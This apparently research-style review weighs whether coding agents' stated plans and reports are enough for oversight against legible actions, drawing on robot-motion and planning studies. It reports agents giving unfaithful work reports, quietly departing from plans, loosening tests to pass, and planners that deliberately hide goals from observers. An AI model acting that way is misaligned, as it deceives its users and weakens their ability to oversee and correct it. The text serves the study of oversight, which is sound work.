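# Stated Intentions and Revealing Actions in Language-Model Agents

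## The question and the argument that words are enough

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as running commands or editing files, and reads the results. Programmers use such agents to write and repair software, and often leave them to work alone. An agent can state in plain language what it is about to do. Many robots cannot, and roboticists have studied how a robot can move so that people watching it recognize its goal early. An agent that can talk may not need this skill, depending on how well its words can replace the information its actions would otherwise have to convey.

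### One task and its three records

The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes a small example. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" (auth.ts is a code file). The model calls a tool to run the project's tests, and three fail. It reads auth.ts and its test file, edits auth.ts, and calls the tool to run the tests again. All three pass. The model then writes "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now" and stops.

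Each of the agent's actions here is a tool call, meaning a named operation with its arguments. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives a full example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which the operation is named "shell" and its arguments are a folder and a command to run there that prints a file. The model only outputs the request. The surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model receives next, and the model then produces another output. The cycle ends when the model outputs a message for the user and no tool call. The usual reference for this reason-act-observe loop is *ReAct* (2022), which had models alternate between "thoughts" and actions. A thought in ReAct affects nothing outside the text, so it returns nothing to observe.

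*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) divides what a session leaves behind into three records. Anthropic's example lacks one of them because the model starts work without announcing anything, but it is easy to imagine a plausible opening statement.

| Record | When it appears | Its content in the auth.ts task | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared plan | Before the work | "I'll run the tests, read the failing code, fix it and run the tests again" (supplied for illustration) | The agent |
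| Action log | During the work | Run tests, three fail; read two files; edit auth.ts; run tests, three pass | The surrounding software |
| Self-report | After the work | "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now" | The agent |

Only the action log is written by something other than the agent. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the software saves every message, tool use and result to a text file on the user's machine. The agent influences the log because it chooses the commands and their wording, but ordinarily it can add to the log only by acting. It can write "all tests pass" in a report without running any tests, but a test run appears in the log only if the agent requests one.

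An agent's plan can be recorded in the same log file as its actions. Codex has a built-in tool, update_plan, whose main argument is the plan, so the agent declares a plan by making a tool call. The log entry for that call shows that the agent declared those steps, but one has to check the other entries to see whether it took them.

The log has limits too. It can confirm that an agent made an edit, but a claim that the edit works needs a further action to check it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which a user asked an agent to repair a database with missing tables. The agent added calls to a set-up routine and reported that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program looked for them. It had made the edit, but the routine discarded every database instruction it received because each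 one began with a comment. When the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared.

### Why roboticists wanted revealing motion

Roboticists could not rely on words to convey a robot's intentions. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, concentrated on motion because it arises naturally in physical tasks and is sometimes the only channel a robot has, as with an industrial arm. The other reason was that the person may already be watching the robot move. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the example of a person and a robot clearing a table side by side. The person is watching the arm and has to choose what to pick up before the arm reaches its target. They call motion legible if it lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently. Dragan did not assume that motion was always the right channel, and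 left open how a robot should choose one for a given task.

### The argument

A coding agent has no arm whose movements people can watch, and it can write a sentence with almost no effort. It should therefore work in whatever way does the job best and tell the user what it is doing. This advice rests on five premises.

1. *Comprehension*: people grasp a goal that the agent states more easily than one they must infer from its actions.
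2. *Sincerity*: the agent states what it is in fact disposed to do.
3. *Persistence*: it keeps to what it stated, or says so when it changes course.
4. *Coverage*: the statement mentions everything the person would object to.
5. *Uptake*: the person reads and understands the statement in time.

The conclusion is that the agent need not choose its actions so as to reveal its intent.

If all five premises hold, the conclusion is hard to reject. The person knows beforehand, and by the easier route, about anything they might want to stop, so a revealing action would add little. But the premises must all hold in the same task. Suppose that Sincerity, Persistence, Coverage and Uptake each held in nine tasks out of ten, independently of one another. All four would then hold in only about two tasks out of three (0.9 to the fourth power is 0.66). They are probably not independent, since long and difficult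 tasks may make several of the premises less likely to hold at once. The arithmetic still shows why finding that agents mostly do what they say would not be enough to establish the conclusion.

If one of the argument's premises is false, there is one less reason to think that agents need not act revealingly, but it doesn't follow that they should. Another remedy might be easier, such as fuller announcements, or binding, in which software prevents the agent from taking any step that is not in its declared plan. Revealing actions would also make up for the failure of some premises better than others. If an agent's statements are insincere, its actions are the obvious place to look for independent evidence. But if the user has not read the statement, a more revealing action log may go unread too, since someone who skips a two-line announcement is unlikely to study forty tool calls.

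### What would count against each premise

To test whether people understand words better than behaviour, a study has to convey the same intention both ways and ask people to predict what comes next. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind. It showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot that signalled its next move through posture, lights, a spoken phrase or written text, and asked what the robot would do. If people predicted as well from posture as from text, that would count against the claim that words are easier to understand. The claim could also hold in general but fail in particular settings. Cohen and colleagues list noise, language differences and a poor viewing angle as practical obstacles to words. A similar test for software agents would compare how well users predict an agent's remaining actions from an announcement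 and from its first few tool calls. Users might predict poorly from an announcement full of jargon.

The useful evidence on Sincerity comes from cases where an agent states a decision and acts at once, because a mismatch cannot be put down to changed circumstances if no new information arrived in between. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, set up this situation at a simulated poker table. In some conditions the language model playing a hand had to name its decision (fold, check, call or raise) in writing before it submitted the move in machine-readable form, so the two could be compared automatically. Frequent contradictions would count against the premise. So would a smaller number of cases in which an agent announced a harmless purpose and then pursued a different one, since that is when the user most needs the warning. Testing the premise does not require a view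 on whether the agent has beliefs or means to deceive, because "disposed" refers only to what the agent would do if things went as it expected.

Persistence concerns whether the agent still follows its plan after the work has turned up surprises. There is reason to doubt that it will, because the model chooses each action from the text in front of it at that moment, and the plan is only one passage in a text that keeps growing. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, point out that in most programming agents a plan is only advisory, and that its influence may fade as error messages and file contents accumulate. Claude Code also replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that this can lose detailed early instructions. An early plan could presumably be lost in the same way.

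We can test Persistence by comparing an agent's plan with its action log. Liu and colleagues do this for the standard routine of fixing a bug, which has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. They score how many of the phases occur, whether they first occur in the right order, and whether the agent adds other kinds of phases. An agent that went straight from navigating to patching and then submitted its work would have skipped half the plan. In these experiments the plan came from the agent's instructions, so the results are only indirect evidence about plans that an agent announces for itself. Also, a departure from the plan counts against Persistence only if the agent doesn't mention it.

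An agent can state its intention sincerely and follow through, yet leave out a step the user would have refused. Suppose it announces that it will get the three tests in the auth.ts task to pass, and does so by loosening them. The announcement was accurate and the agent kept to it, but the user had no warning that the tests would be loosened. Evidence against Coverage therefore requires a standard for what people object to, as well as a statement and a log. That standard can come from complaints in recorded sessions, or from a list of commands that few users would want to discover afterwards. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, for instance, flag forced pushes (which can overwrite a shared copy of the code), hard resets and recursive deletions as irreversible. Simply counting unmentioned steps would not work, because users don't mind unannounced file reads.

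Uptake depends on people and the interfaces they use. Refuting a claim of uptake would require showing that users do not open the announcement, misread it, or reach it only after the agent has acted. Current product designs make each of these a real possibility. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide for developers, tells the model to treat its final answer as the user's first look at the work, because the interface collapses earlier commentary once that answer appears. The same guide recommends prompts that keep the model working instead of ending its turn on a plan, though they have it stop before irreversible or destructive actions. In Claude Code's "auto" mode, which recent versions use by default in interactive terminal sessions, an automated classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones without asking the user. An agent may therefore announce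 an action and start it before the user has read the announcement.

An agent may also not announce its intentions at all. OpenAI advised developers using its earlier GPT-5.3-Codex model to remove prompts for an upfront plan or status updates, because these could make the model stop too soon. Developers partly decide how much an agent announces, and they may have reasons to make it announce less.

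### Stated intentions and stated reasons

Related research examines a different question, whether the reasoning text a model writes explains its answer. Wang's poker study separates the two: whether a stated decision follows from the reasoning written above it, and whether the agent then does what it decided. The argument that words are enough depends only on the second. Suppose the agent working on auth.ts blames an expired login token, announces that it will rewrite the expiry check, and rewrites it. Its diagnosis may be muddled, or may have had nothing to do with why the model chose that edit, but the user still knew which edit was coming and could have stopped it.

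To find out whether reasoning text drives an answer, researchers interfere with the text, for example by cutting it short or inserting mistakes, and check whether the answer changes. To find out whether an announcement was accurate, they only need to compare it with what the agent did next. A stated purpose is harder to classify, because "I'm trying to fix the expiry check" sounds like both a reason and a forecast. It counts as an announcement of intent to the extent that it lets the user predict further actions, which can then be checked against it. By the same rule, if an agent writes in its visible reasoning that it will delete a cache next, that remark is an announcement, regardless of whether the surrounding reasoning drives the answer.

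## How an action can reveal a goal

Roboticists have worked out in detail how an agent can choose actions that reveal its intent. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished legible motion, which shows an observer the goal early, from predictable motion, which is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

The two properties depend on inferences that run in opposite directions. People reason from behaviour to goal when they see someone pour coffee beans into a grinder and infer that the person is making coffee, and from goal to behaviour when they know that someone is making coffee and expect the beans to go into the grinder. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this with handwriting. People write a diary in their usual hand, as anyone who knows them would expect, but they write more carefully when a stranger has to read their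 writing.

Predictable motion is often legible too. If a robot in a corridor heads straight for one end, its path leads away from the other, so the expected movement also reveals the goal. Predictable motion is less legible when two possible goals are close together. An arm that reaches straight for one of two neighbouring cups moves as expected, but for much of the reach it could be going for either. It would show its goal sooner by swinging wide of the wrong cup, though this movement would be less direct.

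A user who has read and believed the announcement "I'll fix the expiry check" already knows the agent's goal. The agent's actions then only need to fit that goal, and a detour meant to signal it would puzzle the user. Legibility matters when the user has not read the announcement or has reason to doubt it.

In AI governance, "legibility" often means how well people can understand an account of an agent's decisions, including its planning, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning. The roboticists' definition concerns only the agent's behaviour. An agent that explains itself at length could do well by the governance standard even if its actions alone revealed little about its goal.

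### A model of the observer

To plan a legible movement, a robot must estimate what a person watching will conclude. Dragan and Srinivasa make this estimate by assuming that people expect a robot to act efficiently. Every path has a cost C, such as its length, and C* is the lowest cost of any path between two points. Suppose the robot started at S and has now reached Q. The model estimates how probable the observer thinks each goal G is, in three steps.

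1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given the path so far is proportional to the goal's prior probability (how likely the observer thought it beforehand) times the probability of seeing that path if the robot had that goal.
2. The observer does not rule out inefficient paths but finds them less likely, and the probability falls exponentially as the cost rises.
3. The robot could finish its journey in many ways. The model approximates them all by the cheapest one.

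The result is:

P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(S to Q) − C*(Q to G)) / exp(−C*(S to G))

The numerator contains the cost of the robot's path so far plus that of the lowest-cost path from its current position to G. The denominator contains the cost of the best path from the start to G. The difference between these costs is the extra cost of the robot's detour if G is its goal. The observer therefore favours the goal that makes the robot's path look least wasteful, after adjusting for how likely each goal seemed beforehand.

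A legibility score combines these estimates into one number for a complete path. It is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal during the movement, with earlier moments counting for more. A simple choice is to weight each moment by the time remaining. Without such weighting, a path with a confusing start could still score well if its finish were very clear, even though the observer no longer needs the information by then.

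### Two goals and two paths

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and has two possible goals, A at (−1, 4) and B at (1, 4). The observer thinks the goals are equally likely, and the cost of a path is its length. The robot is going to B.

If the robot moves in a straight line, it passes through (0.5, 2) at the halfway point. From there, B is 2.06 units away and A is 2.5. The path so far has the same length whichever goal it has, and the two goals are equally far from the start, so only the remaining distances matter. The observer gives B a probability of exp(−2.06) / (exp(−2.06) + exp(−2.5)), or about 0.61.

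Now suppose the robot goes by way of (1.5, 2) instead. At that point B is still 2.06 units away, but A is 3.2 units away, and the probability of B rises to about 0.76. The detour is slightly wasteful if the robot is going to B, since it makes the path about 11% longer than the straight one, but it would be much more wasteful if the robot were going to A.

| Height reached | Probability of B, straight path | Probability of B, bent path |
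|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 4 (at B) | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The bent path is as clear at height 1 as the straight path is at height 2. If the robot reaches each height at the same moment on both paths, weighting these five readings by the time remaining gives legibility scores of roughly 0.56 for the straight path and 0.62 for the bent one. The probability of B reaches only 0.88 even when the robot arrives there, because the model gives some probability to the robot continuing to A.

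These figures are better for comparing paths than for forecasting what a real person would think. If the same layout were twice as large, the halfway probabilities would be 0.71 and 0.91, since every detour would be twice as long. The probabilities also depend on the observer's starting beliefs. An observer who initially thought A three times as likely as B would consider them almost equally likely at the halfway point of the bent path.

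Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction between legible and predictable motion with videos of a reaching task with two nearby targets. They recruited 432 people online and showed them a moving dot, the two-armed robot HERB or a human. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target, with earlier correct answers scoring higher. Legible movements scored 6.75 on average and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. Other participants imagined the movement they expected, then rated how well the video matched it on a seven-point scale. They rated predictable movements 0.8 points higher. Both effect sizes were small, so the experiment is better evidence for the distinction than for a large practical gain from legible motion.

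### Choosing one action at a time

Scoring a complete path is of little use to a robot that has to respond to a person from moment to moment. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that scores single actions. It is used on robot arms that a person with a motor impairment steers by joystick while the robot guesses the target and helps. The robot's movement has to reveal which goal it has attributed to the user, because the robot has no goal of its own.

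Their measure compares how likely an action would be under the goal the robot has inferred with how likely it would be under the most confusable alternative:

legibility of action a = log P(a | inferred goal) − log P(a | most confusable other goal)

A positive value means the action fits the inferred goal better than any other goal. A value near zero means it fits some other goal equally well, and a negative value means it fits another goal better.

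In the two-goal example, suppose that an action's probability rises exponentially with the progress it makes towards a goal, and that the robot takes one step of length 1 from the start. A step straight towards B is about 1.16 times as likely if the goal is B as if it is A. For a step towards (1.5, 2), the ratio is about 1.42. For a step directly to the right, it is 1.6, but that step brings the robot only 0.12 units closer to B. A robot that maximized only legibility would therefore make poor progress. Liu, Li and colleagues avoid this by having the robot maximize a weighted sum of legibility and closeness to the target.

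The first test of the method was a simulation with 20 people and two targets in nearly the same direction. Halfway through each attempt, the program paused and participants said which target they thought the robot had inferred. They were right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, 96% with a moderate weight on legibility and 99% with a high one. Some participants found the robot too assertive at the high setting, and average ratings of the collaboration were no better than at the moderate setting. In a second study, 15 people used a real arm to reach one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance reduced their joystick effort by 27% but made the task take 12% longer. Neither study directly tested what happens when the robot is confident about the wrong target. In that case, legible motion might help the user notice the error or make the robot harder to overrule.

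This version is easier to apply to language-model agents because it requires neither a path nor a distance. It only needs an estimate of how likely each action is under each goal, and a tool call can have such a probability just as an arm movement can. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) also applies legibility to whole task plans.

### Working beside a legible robot

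Being able to recognize a robot's goal in a video does not necessarily help people work better with the robot. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the participant gathered the ingredients for that colour. The sooner participants recognized which cup the robot was reaching for, the sooner they could begin.

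Each participant did the task with predictable, legible and functional motion, in a sequence that varied between participants. Functional motion merely reached the cup without hitting anything. The researchers generated several functional movements for each reach and deliberately used the least legible, so this condition shows how badly an ordinary motion planner can do rather than how it does on average. All movements took the same amount of time. The main test was the third order, when the two remaining cups stood close together.

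Participants recognized the right cup 33% sooner with legible than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster with it. They took by far the longest with functional motion. On the first order, where the cups stood far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion. Fifteen participants finished the whole task sooner with legible than with predictable motion, but the average difference was not statistically significant. Some participants who guessed the cup early looked back at the robot to check, which used up part of the time they had gained.

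The participants' descriptions of the motion were less reliable than their reactions to it. Their ratings of predictability and legibility were strongly correlated (0.91), although the researchers had expected them to rate the direct movement as more predictable and the exaggerated one as more legible. Participants tended to rate the exaggerated movement as more predictable too. Some called it natural or efficient, and some mistakenly said that the direct movement had started towards the wrong cup. They seem to have convinced themselves that they would have expected whichever motion made their own job easier.

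A follow-up with 16 people online supports this reading. They pictured the movement they expected and then watched both movements, without having to work out the goal. About 70% said the direct movement better matched what they had pictured. This is some evidence that people expect straightforward behaviour when they don't need to infer a goal, as the point about announcements would suggest. It also means that asking users whether an agent behaved as expected is a poor measure of predictability if they had to coordinate with the agent at the same time.

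### What the model assumes

The model assumes that the observer chooses among a short list of known goals and never concludes that the robot is doing something else. The formula can therefore reward endless exaggeration. If the robot in the two-goal example went by way of (3, 2), the halfway probability of B would rise to 0.84, although the path would be 56% longer than the straight one. Real people start to doubt that the robot is heading for either goal when its path is too exaggerated. Dragan and Srinivasa varied how far a moving dot could stray from the efficient path and found that, beyond a certain point, more exaggeration brought no further benefit. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. The most extreme path left them less confident than a moderate one did, and more inclined to think that the dot was going to neither target. The researchers therefore limited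 how inefficient a legible path may be.

The list also has to contain the right kind of goal. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk towards a robot in a hallway. People moved more smoothly when the robot's motion showed which side it would pass on than when it showed the robot's destination, which a pedestrian does not need to know. Similarly, a programmer watching an agent may already know that it is fixing a bug, but want to know whether it will change the tests to do so.

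*A shared idea of efficiency.* The robot must know what the observer counts as efficient. In the video experiment, HERB's direct reach did not match people's expectations better than its exaggerated one. The researchers asked five more people how they expected the robot to reach and got five different answers. One thought the robot's hand would knock over the other object if it went straight, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that a predictable robot would have to adapt to the individual observer.

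Inferring a goal from an action assumes that the agent is roughly efficient. The observer treats a detour as evidence about the goal, so an inefficient agent is easily misread. In the tea study, some participants said that the functional robot was searching for a cup or had tricked them, although its odd path came from a planner that samples movements at random. An agent that can predict what an observer will infer can also act to hide its goal, so actions are not automatically more reliable than words. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that produces simulated reaching movements at any chosen level of legibility, from very clear to deliberately ambiguous.

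The basic model assumes that the observer sees the whole movement as it happens. Goyal and colleagues add a parameter for inattention, which divides every cost before the observer compares goals. In the two-goal example, setting it to 2 reduces the probability of B halfway along the bent path from 0.76 to 0.64. As the parameter grows without limit, the probability falls to 0.5 and the motion reveals nothing about the goal. Real distraction was less damaging in their second hallway study, also with 45 people. Legible motion still helped distracted people move smoothly, although their ratings of the robot did not consistently reflect this. The assumption that people watch the action as it happens is harder to meet with an agent's text log, which they often read only after the work is done.

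Even an attentive observer may not act on what a motion reveals. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm placing coloured shapes in matching holes, and to push the arm to the right place if it was going wrong. Without correction, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of its attempts for some participants and 25% for others. Participants were more likely to withhold necessary corrections from the worse robot and to make unnecessary ones to the better robot, although the researchers had expected people to trust the better robot too much and overlook its errors. People's responses to a movement depended partly on the robot's record, which the Bayesian observer model leaves out.

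## Revealing plans in classical AI planning

Classical planning is the branch of AI that studies tasks made up of separate steps, some of which become possible only after others, such as delivering a parcel or repairing a program. Researchers in this field have adapted legible motion to whole sequences of actions, which brings the idea closer to what a language-model agent does.

### Inferring a goal with a planner

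A classical planning problem has four parts: facts that can be true or false, an initial state that specifies which are true at the start, a set of actions, and a goal, which is the set of facts that must be true at the end. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the agent can take it), effects (facts it makes true or false) and a cost. For example, a mail robot can put a parcel down in an office only if it is in that office and holding the parcel. Afterwards, the parcel is in the office and the robot's gripper is empty. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal, and a planner is a program that searches for a plan with a low total cost.

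Goal recognition is the reverse problem, in which an observer sees some actions and has to work out the goal. In 2009 and 2010, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner showed that an ordinary planner can do this too. They treated a goal as likely if reaching it through the observed actions costs little more than reaching it otherwise. For each candidate goal G and observed sequence O, the 2010 method works as follows.

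1. Find c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that includes the observed actions in order.
2. Find c(G, not O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not.
3. Convert the difference into a likelihood: P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × [c(G, O) − c(G, not O)])). The number β sets how efficient the observer expects the agent to be.
4. Apply Bayes' rule, as in the model of legible motion.

*Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) points out that this method takes two planner runs for every candidate goal. The 2009 version was stricter. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (2016) states that under this version, a goal explains the observations only if the lowest-cost plan that includes them has the same cost as the lowest-cost plan overall, so a single wasted step rules the goal out.

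### A delivery with two routes

Suppose a mail robot has to take a parcel to office B, and an observer thinks office A is just as likely. A plan's length is its number of actions. From the mail room, the robot can take the main corridor, which reaches a junction with a door to each office in three moves, or a back passage, which reaches office B in five.

The delivery takes six steps by the main corridor: pick up the parcel, make three moves to the junction, enter office B and put the parcel down. The first four steps are the same as in the best plan for office A. The delivery takes seven steps by the back passage and shares only the first step, picking up the parcel, with the plan for office A.

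*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) gives a simple way to score the two plans, which penalizes wasted steps in the same way as the model of legible motion. After two steps along the back passage, the robot can still deliver to B in seven steps altogether, one more than necessary. Delivering to A would take eight, two more than necessary, because the robot would have to turn round. With β set to 1, the probability that the robot is delivering to B is exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(−2)), or 0.73.

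| Steps taken | Probability of B, main corridor | Probability of B, back passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.98 (delivered) | 0.88 |
| 7 | | 0.98 (delivered) |

Taking the back passage brings the observer's probability for B to 0.88 after three steps instead of five, and raises its average over the whole plan from 0.64 to 0.82. The route adds one step, which makes the delivery 17% longer. The extra step is worthwhile if somebody can use the two steps' notice, for instance to stop a parcel going to the wrong office, but not if people only look at the delivery record in the evening.

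The result also depends on the recognition formula. The back passage is not the shortest way to either office, so after two steps along it, the strict 2009 rule excludes both goals. The 2010 formula gives B a probability of 0.69 at that point, but only 0.43 after two steps along the main corridor. Choosing the corridor is slight evidence for A because the back passage would add only one step to a trip to B but three to a trip to A.

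### Choosing actions for the observer

MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2018), in *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*, put a goal recognizer inside a planner. "Transparent" is their word for legible. They acknowledge that an agent could announce its goal, but doubt that this always works. For example, a person supervising a team of robots could not follow them all talking at once. Their planner chooses each action in four steps.

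1. It starts from an assumed observer, defined by a recognition formula and prior beliefs about the goals.
2. It simulates possible sequences of actions and, after each action, estimates what the observer would now believe.
3. It scores each sequence by how close those beliefs are, on average, to certainty about the true goal. A sequence that makes the goal clear late has a poor average.
4. It takes the first action of the best sequence, then repeats the process.

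The planner stops when the true goal leads its nearest rival by at least 1 divided by the number of candidate goals. With two offices, the required lead is 0.5, which the mail robot would reach after three steps by the back passage or five by the main corridor. An ordinary planner can then plan the remaining steps.

The planner need not make progress towards the goal before it stops. In one example, a robot has to stack lettered blocks to spell BASH, and the observer thinks the word could also be HABS. The efficient first move, putting the H on the table, fits both words. The transparent planner instead picks up the S and builds ASH on top of the B. It then takes the A off, and may put it back to repeat the message.

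MacNally and colleagues tested the planner on simulated observers in nine planning domains and compared it with LAMA, a standard planner that pursues only the goal. For observers using the 2010 formula, the transparent planner needed on average between 44% and 85% as many actions as LAMA to make its goal clear, depending on the domain. For observers that looked for landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must contain, it needed between 96% and 192% as many, because moves like the repeated stacking postponed the landmarks. The method worked well when the observers' reasoning roughly matched the planner's model of them, but could delay recognition of the goal when it didn't. The researchers counted actions only until the goal was clear, so these figures don't show how much the detours lengthened the whole task.

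### An observer who sees only part of the work

The simulated observers saw every action, whereas the observer in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) receives only signals, such as "the robot is holding something". Different actions can produce the same signal, so the observer keeps the set of all states consistent with the signals so far. A plan is *j-legible* if it achieves the true goal and leaves at most j candidate goals compatible with the final set of states. This definition uses no probabilities and does not assume that the robot is efficient. A goal counts as compatible as long as some plan for it, however roundabout, fits the signals.

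The planner keeps track of both the real state and the observer's set of possible states. It prefers actions that bring the robot closer to its goal and move the observer's set further from the goals the observer should rule out. Almost the same program hides the goal if this preference is reversed. In a demonstration, a robot added sugar to a cup while a person thought it might be adding salt. To be legible, the robot asked the person to pass a labelled container of sugar, which also got their attention. To be secretive, it asked the person to stir and took sugar from an unlabelled container while they were busy.

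Kulkarni and colleagues assume that the observer receives the signals after the plan is over, much as a user might read an action log. This makes their definition weaker than legibility as roboticists define it. In their example, a robot can build either a chair or a table. Both have legs, so the robot signals "chair" by starting with the seat. But j-legibility depends only on the observer's final set, so a robot that fitted the legs first and the seat last could also satisfy it.

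Finding such plans takes a lot of computation. Kulkarni and colleagues proved that deciding whether one exists is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Their test problems had at most 96 actions, yet average solving times ranged from 14 seconds in one domain to 383 seconds in another. Four of the 35 problems had no solution, even though a plan only had to narrow five candidate goals to three.

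### Using existing planners

*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, by Persiani and Hellström, uses an existing planner instead of a special one. The planner generates up to 200 different plans for the true goal by repeatedly forbidding the plans it has already found. A recognizer then estimates the observer's beliefs after every step of every plan. For each goal, it divides the cost of the lowest-cost plan by the cost of the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions, and it treats goals with a higher ratio as more likely. After two steps by the back passage, the ratio would be 6/7 for office B and 6/8 for office A. The method scores each plan by averaging how well the beliefs match the true goal and subtracting a penalty for length, then selects the plan with the best score.

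Persiani and Hellström ran it on ten problems in each of nine standard domains, with four candidate goals per problem. They compared the selected plan with the cheapest one. With 200 plans to choose from and no length penalty, the selected plans scored 1.54 times as high for legibility on average and were 2.09 times as long. With 50 plans the figures were 1.31 and 1.36, so the larger choice increased length much more than legibility. A strong penalty removed nearly all of the benefit along with the cost (1.01 and 1.00). The averages conceal large differences between domains, as these results for 200 plans and a fully informed observer show:

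| Domain | Legibility ratio, no penalty | Length ratio, no penalty | Legibility ratio, mild penalty | Length ratio, mild penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks world | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

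In the campus domain, making plans more legible added little to their length. In the grid domain, plans became a third longer with almost no gain in legibility, and in intrusion detection the method found no plan more legible than the optimal one. In logistics and blocks world, looping could raise a plan's legibility score, which explains some of the extreme lengths.

The researchers also simulated less informed observers by randomly deleting actions and their details. With 80% deleted and no penalty, the legibility ratio fell from 3.08 to 1.15 in logistics but rose from 1.00 to 1.16 in intrusion detection. It is therefore hard to predict how much a legible plan will help someone who sees an incomplete record. The ratios also do not show how much better a person would do, since the score measures agreement between probability distributions and no people took part.

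### Changing the surroundings instead

Goal recognition design, which Keren, Gal and Karpas introduced in 2014, changes the agent's environment instead of its planning. Its main measure is worst case distinctiveness, which *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* defines as the largest number of steps an agent can take before the observed part of its path reveals its goal.

In the delivery example the measure is 4, assuming that the robot always takes a shortest plan. Locking the door between the junction and office B would reduce it to 1, because every delivery to B would then have to use the back passage. The second step would also reveal when a delivery was going to A, although the robot would make those deliveries the same way as before. But each delivery to B would take an extra step, even when nobody was watching.

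How much an action reveals also depends on where the sensors are. If the observer cannot see the start of either route, the robot reveals nothing at first by taking the back passage. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* therefore studies where best to add sensors. A camera at the mail-room door would show which way the robot turned.

### What remains to be revealed when the goal is known

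If the robot has announced that the parcel is for office B, its route no longer has to convey the goal. The observer may still wonder which way it will go, or why it went that way. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, found that planning researchers used overlapping and sometimes conflicting terms for these matters, and proposed a taxonomy. The main properties are:

| Property | Does the observer know the goal? | Definition in one line |
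|---|---|---|
| Goal legibility | No | Maximize P(true goal \| actions so far) |
| Plan legibility | Yes | At least m plans fit the observations, and δ(p, q) ≤ d for any two of them |
| Explicability | Yes | Minimize δ(actual plan, plan the observer expects) |
| t-predictability | Yes | Maximize P(remaining actions \| goal, first t actions) |

Here δ is a distance between two plans, such as their difference in cost or the proportion of actions they do not share. The definition of plan legibility is from Kulkarni and colleagues. Chakraborti and colleagues use "plan legibility" to mean goal legibility.

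The back passage does well only on goal legibility. An observer who knows that the parcel is for B would expect the robot to take the main corridor, so the longer route is less explicable. It is also less predictable. If the robot's only alternative to carrying on is to turn back and use the other route, the probability that it will carry on is 0.95 after two steps along the corridor. After two steps along the back passage, the probability is 0.73, because turning back would take only one step more than carrying on.

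*Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (Fisac, Liu et al., 2018) introduced t-predictability. In its example, a robot has to visit five targets. The shortest route begins at target 5 and leaves the order of targets 1, 2 and 3 unclear. If the robot begins at target 1 instead, people can easily guess that it will continue through 2, 3, 4 and 5. A t-predictable planner can change the rest of the plan to make it easier to guess, whereas a legible robot has a fixed goal to convey.

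In an online experiment, 200 people saw a robot visit zero, one or two targets and then predicted the rest of its route. The model's estimates of their accuracy correlated strongly with their actual accuracy (0.87). People who had seen one target predicted best when the robot had planned for an observer who would see one. Planning for two observed targets produced routes that began oddly, which confused or frustrated some participants. In a second study, 14 people had to get a small remote-controlled robot to certain targets before an autonomous robot arrived. They succeeded more often when the autonomous robot made its route clear from the first target than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of them preferred working with the clearer robot.

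These studies show that actions can reveal useful information to people who already know the goal, but not that actions do this better than words. A declared plan listing the targets in order would have given participants the answer.

### When the observer has a different picture of the task

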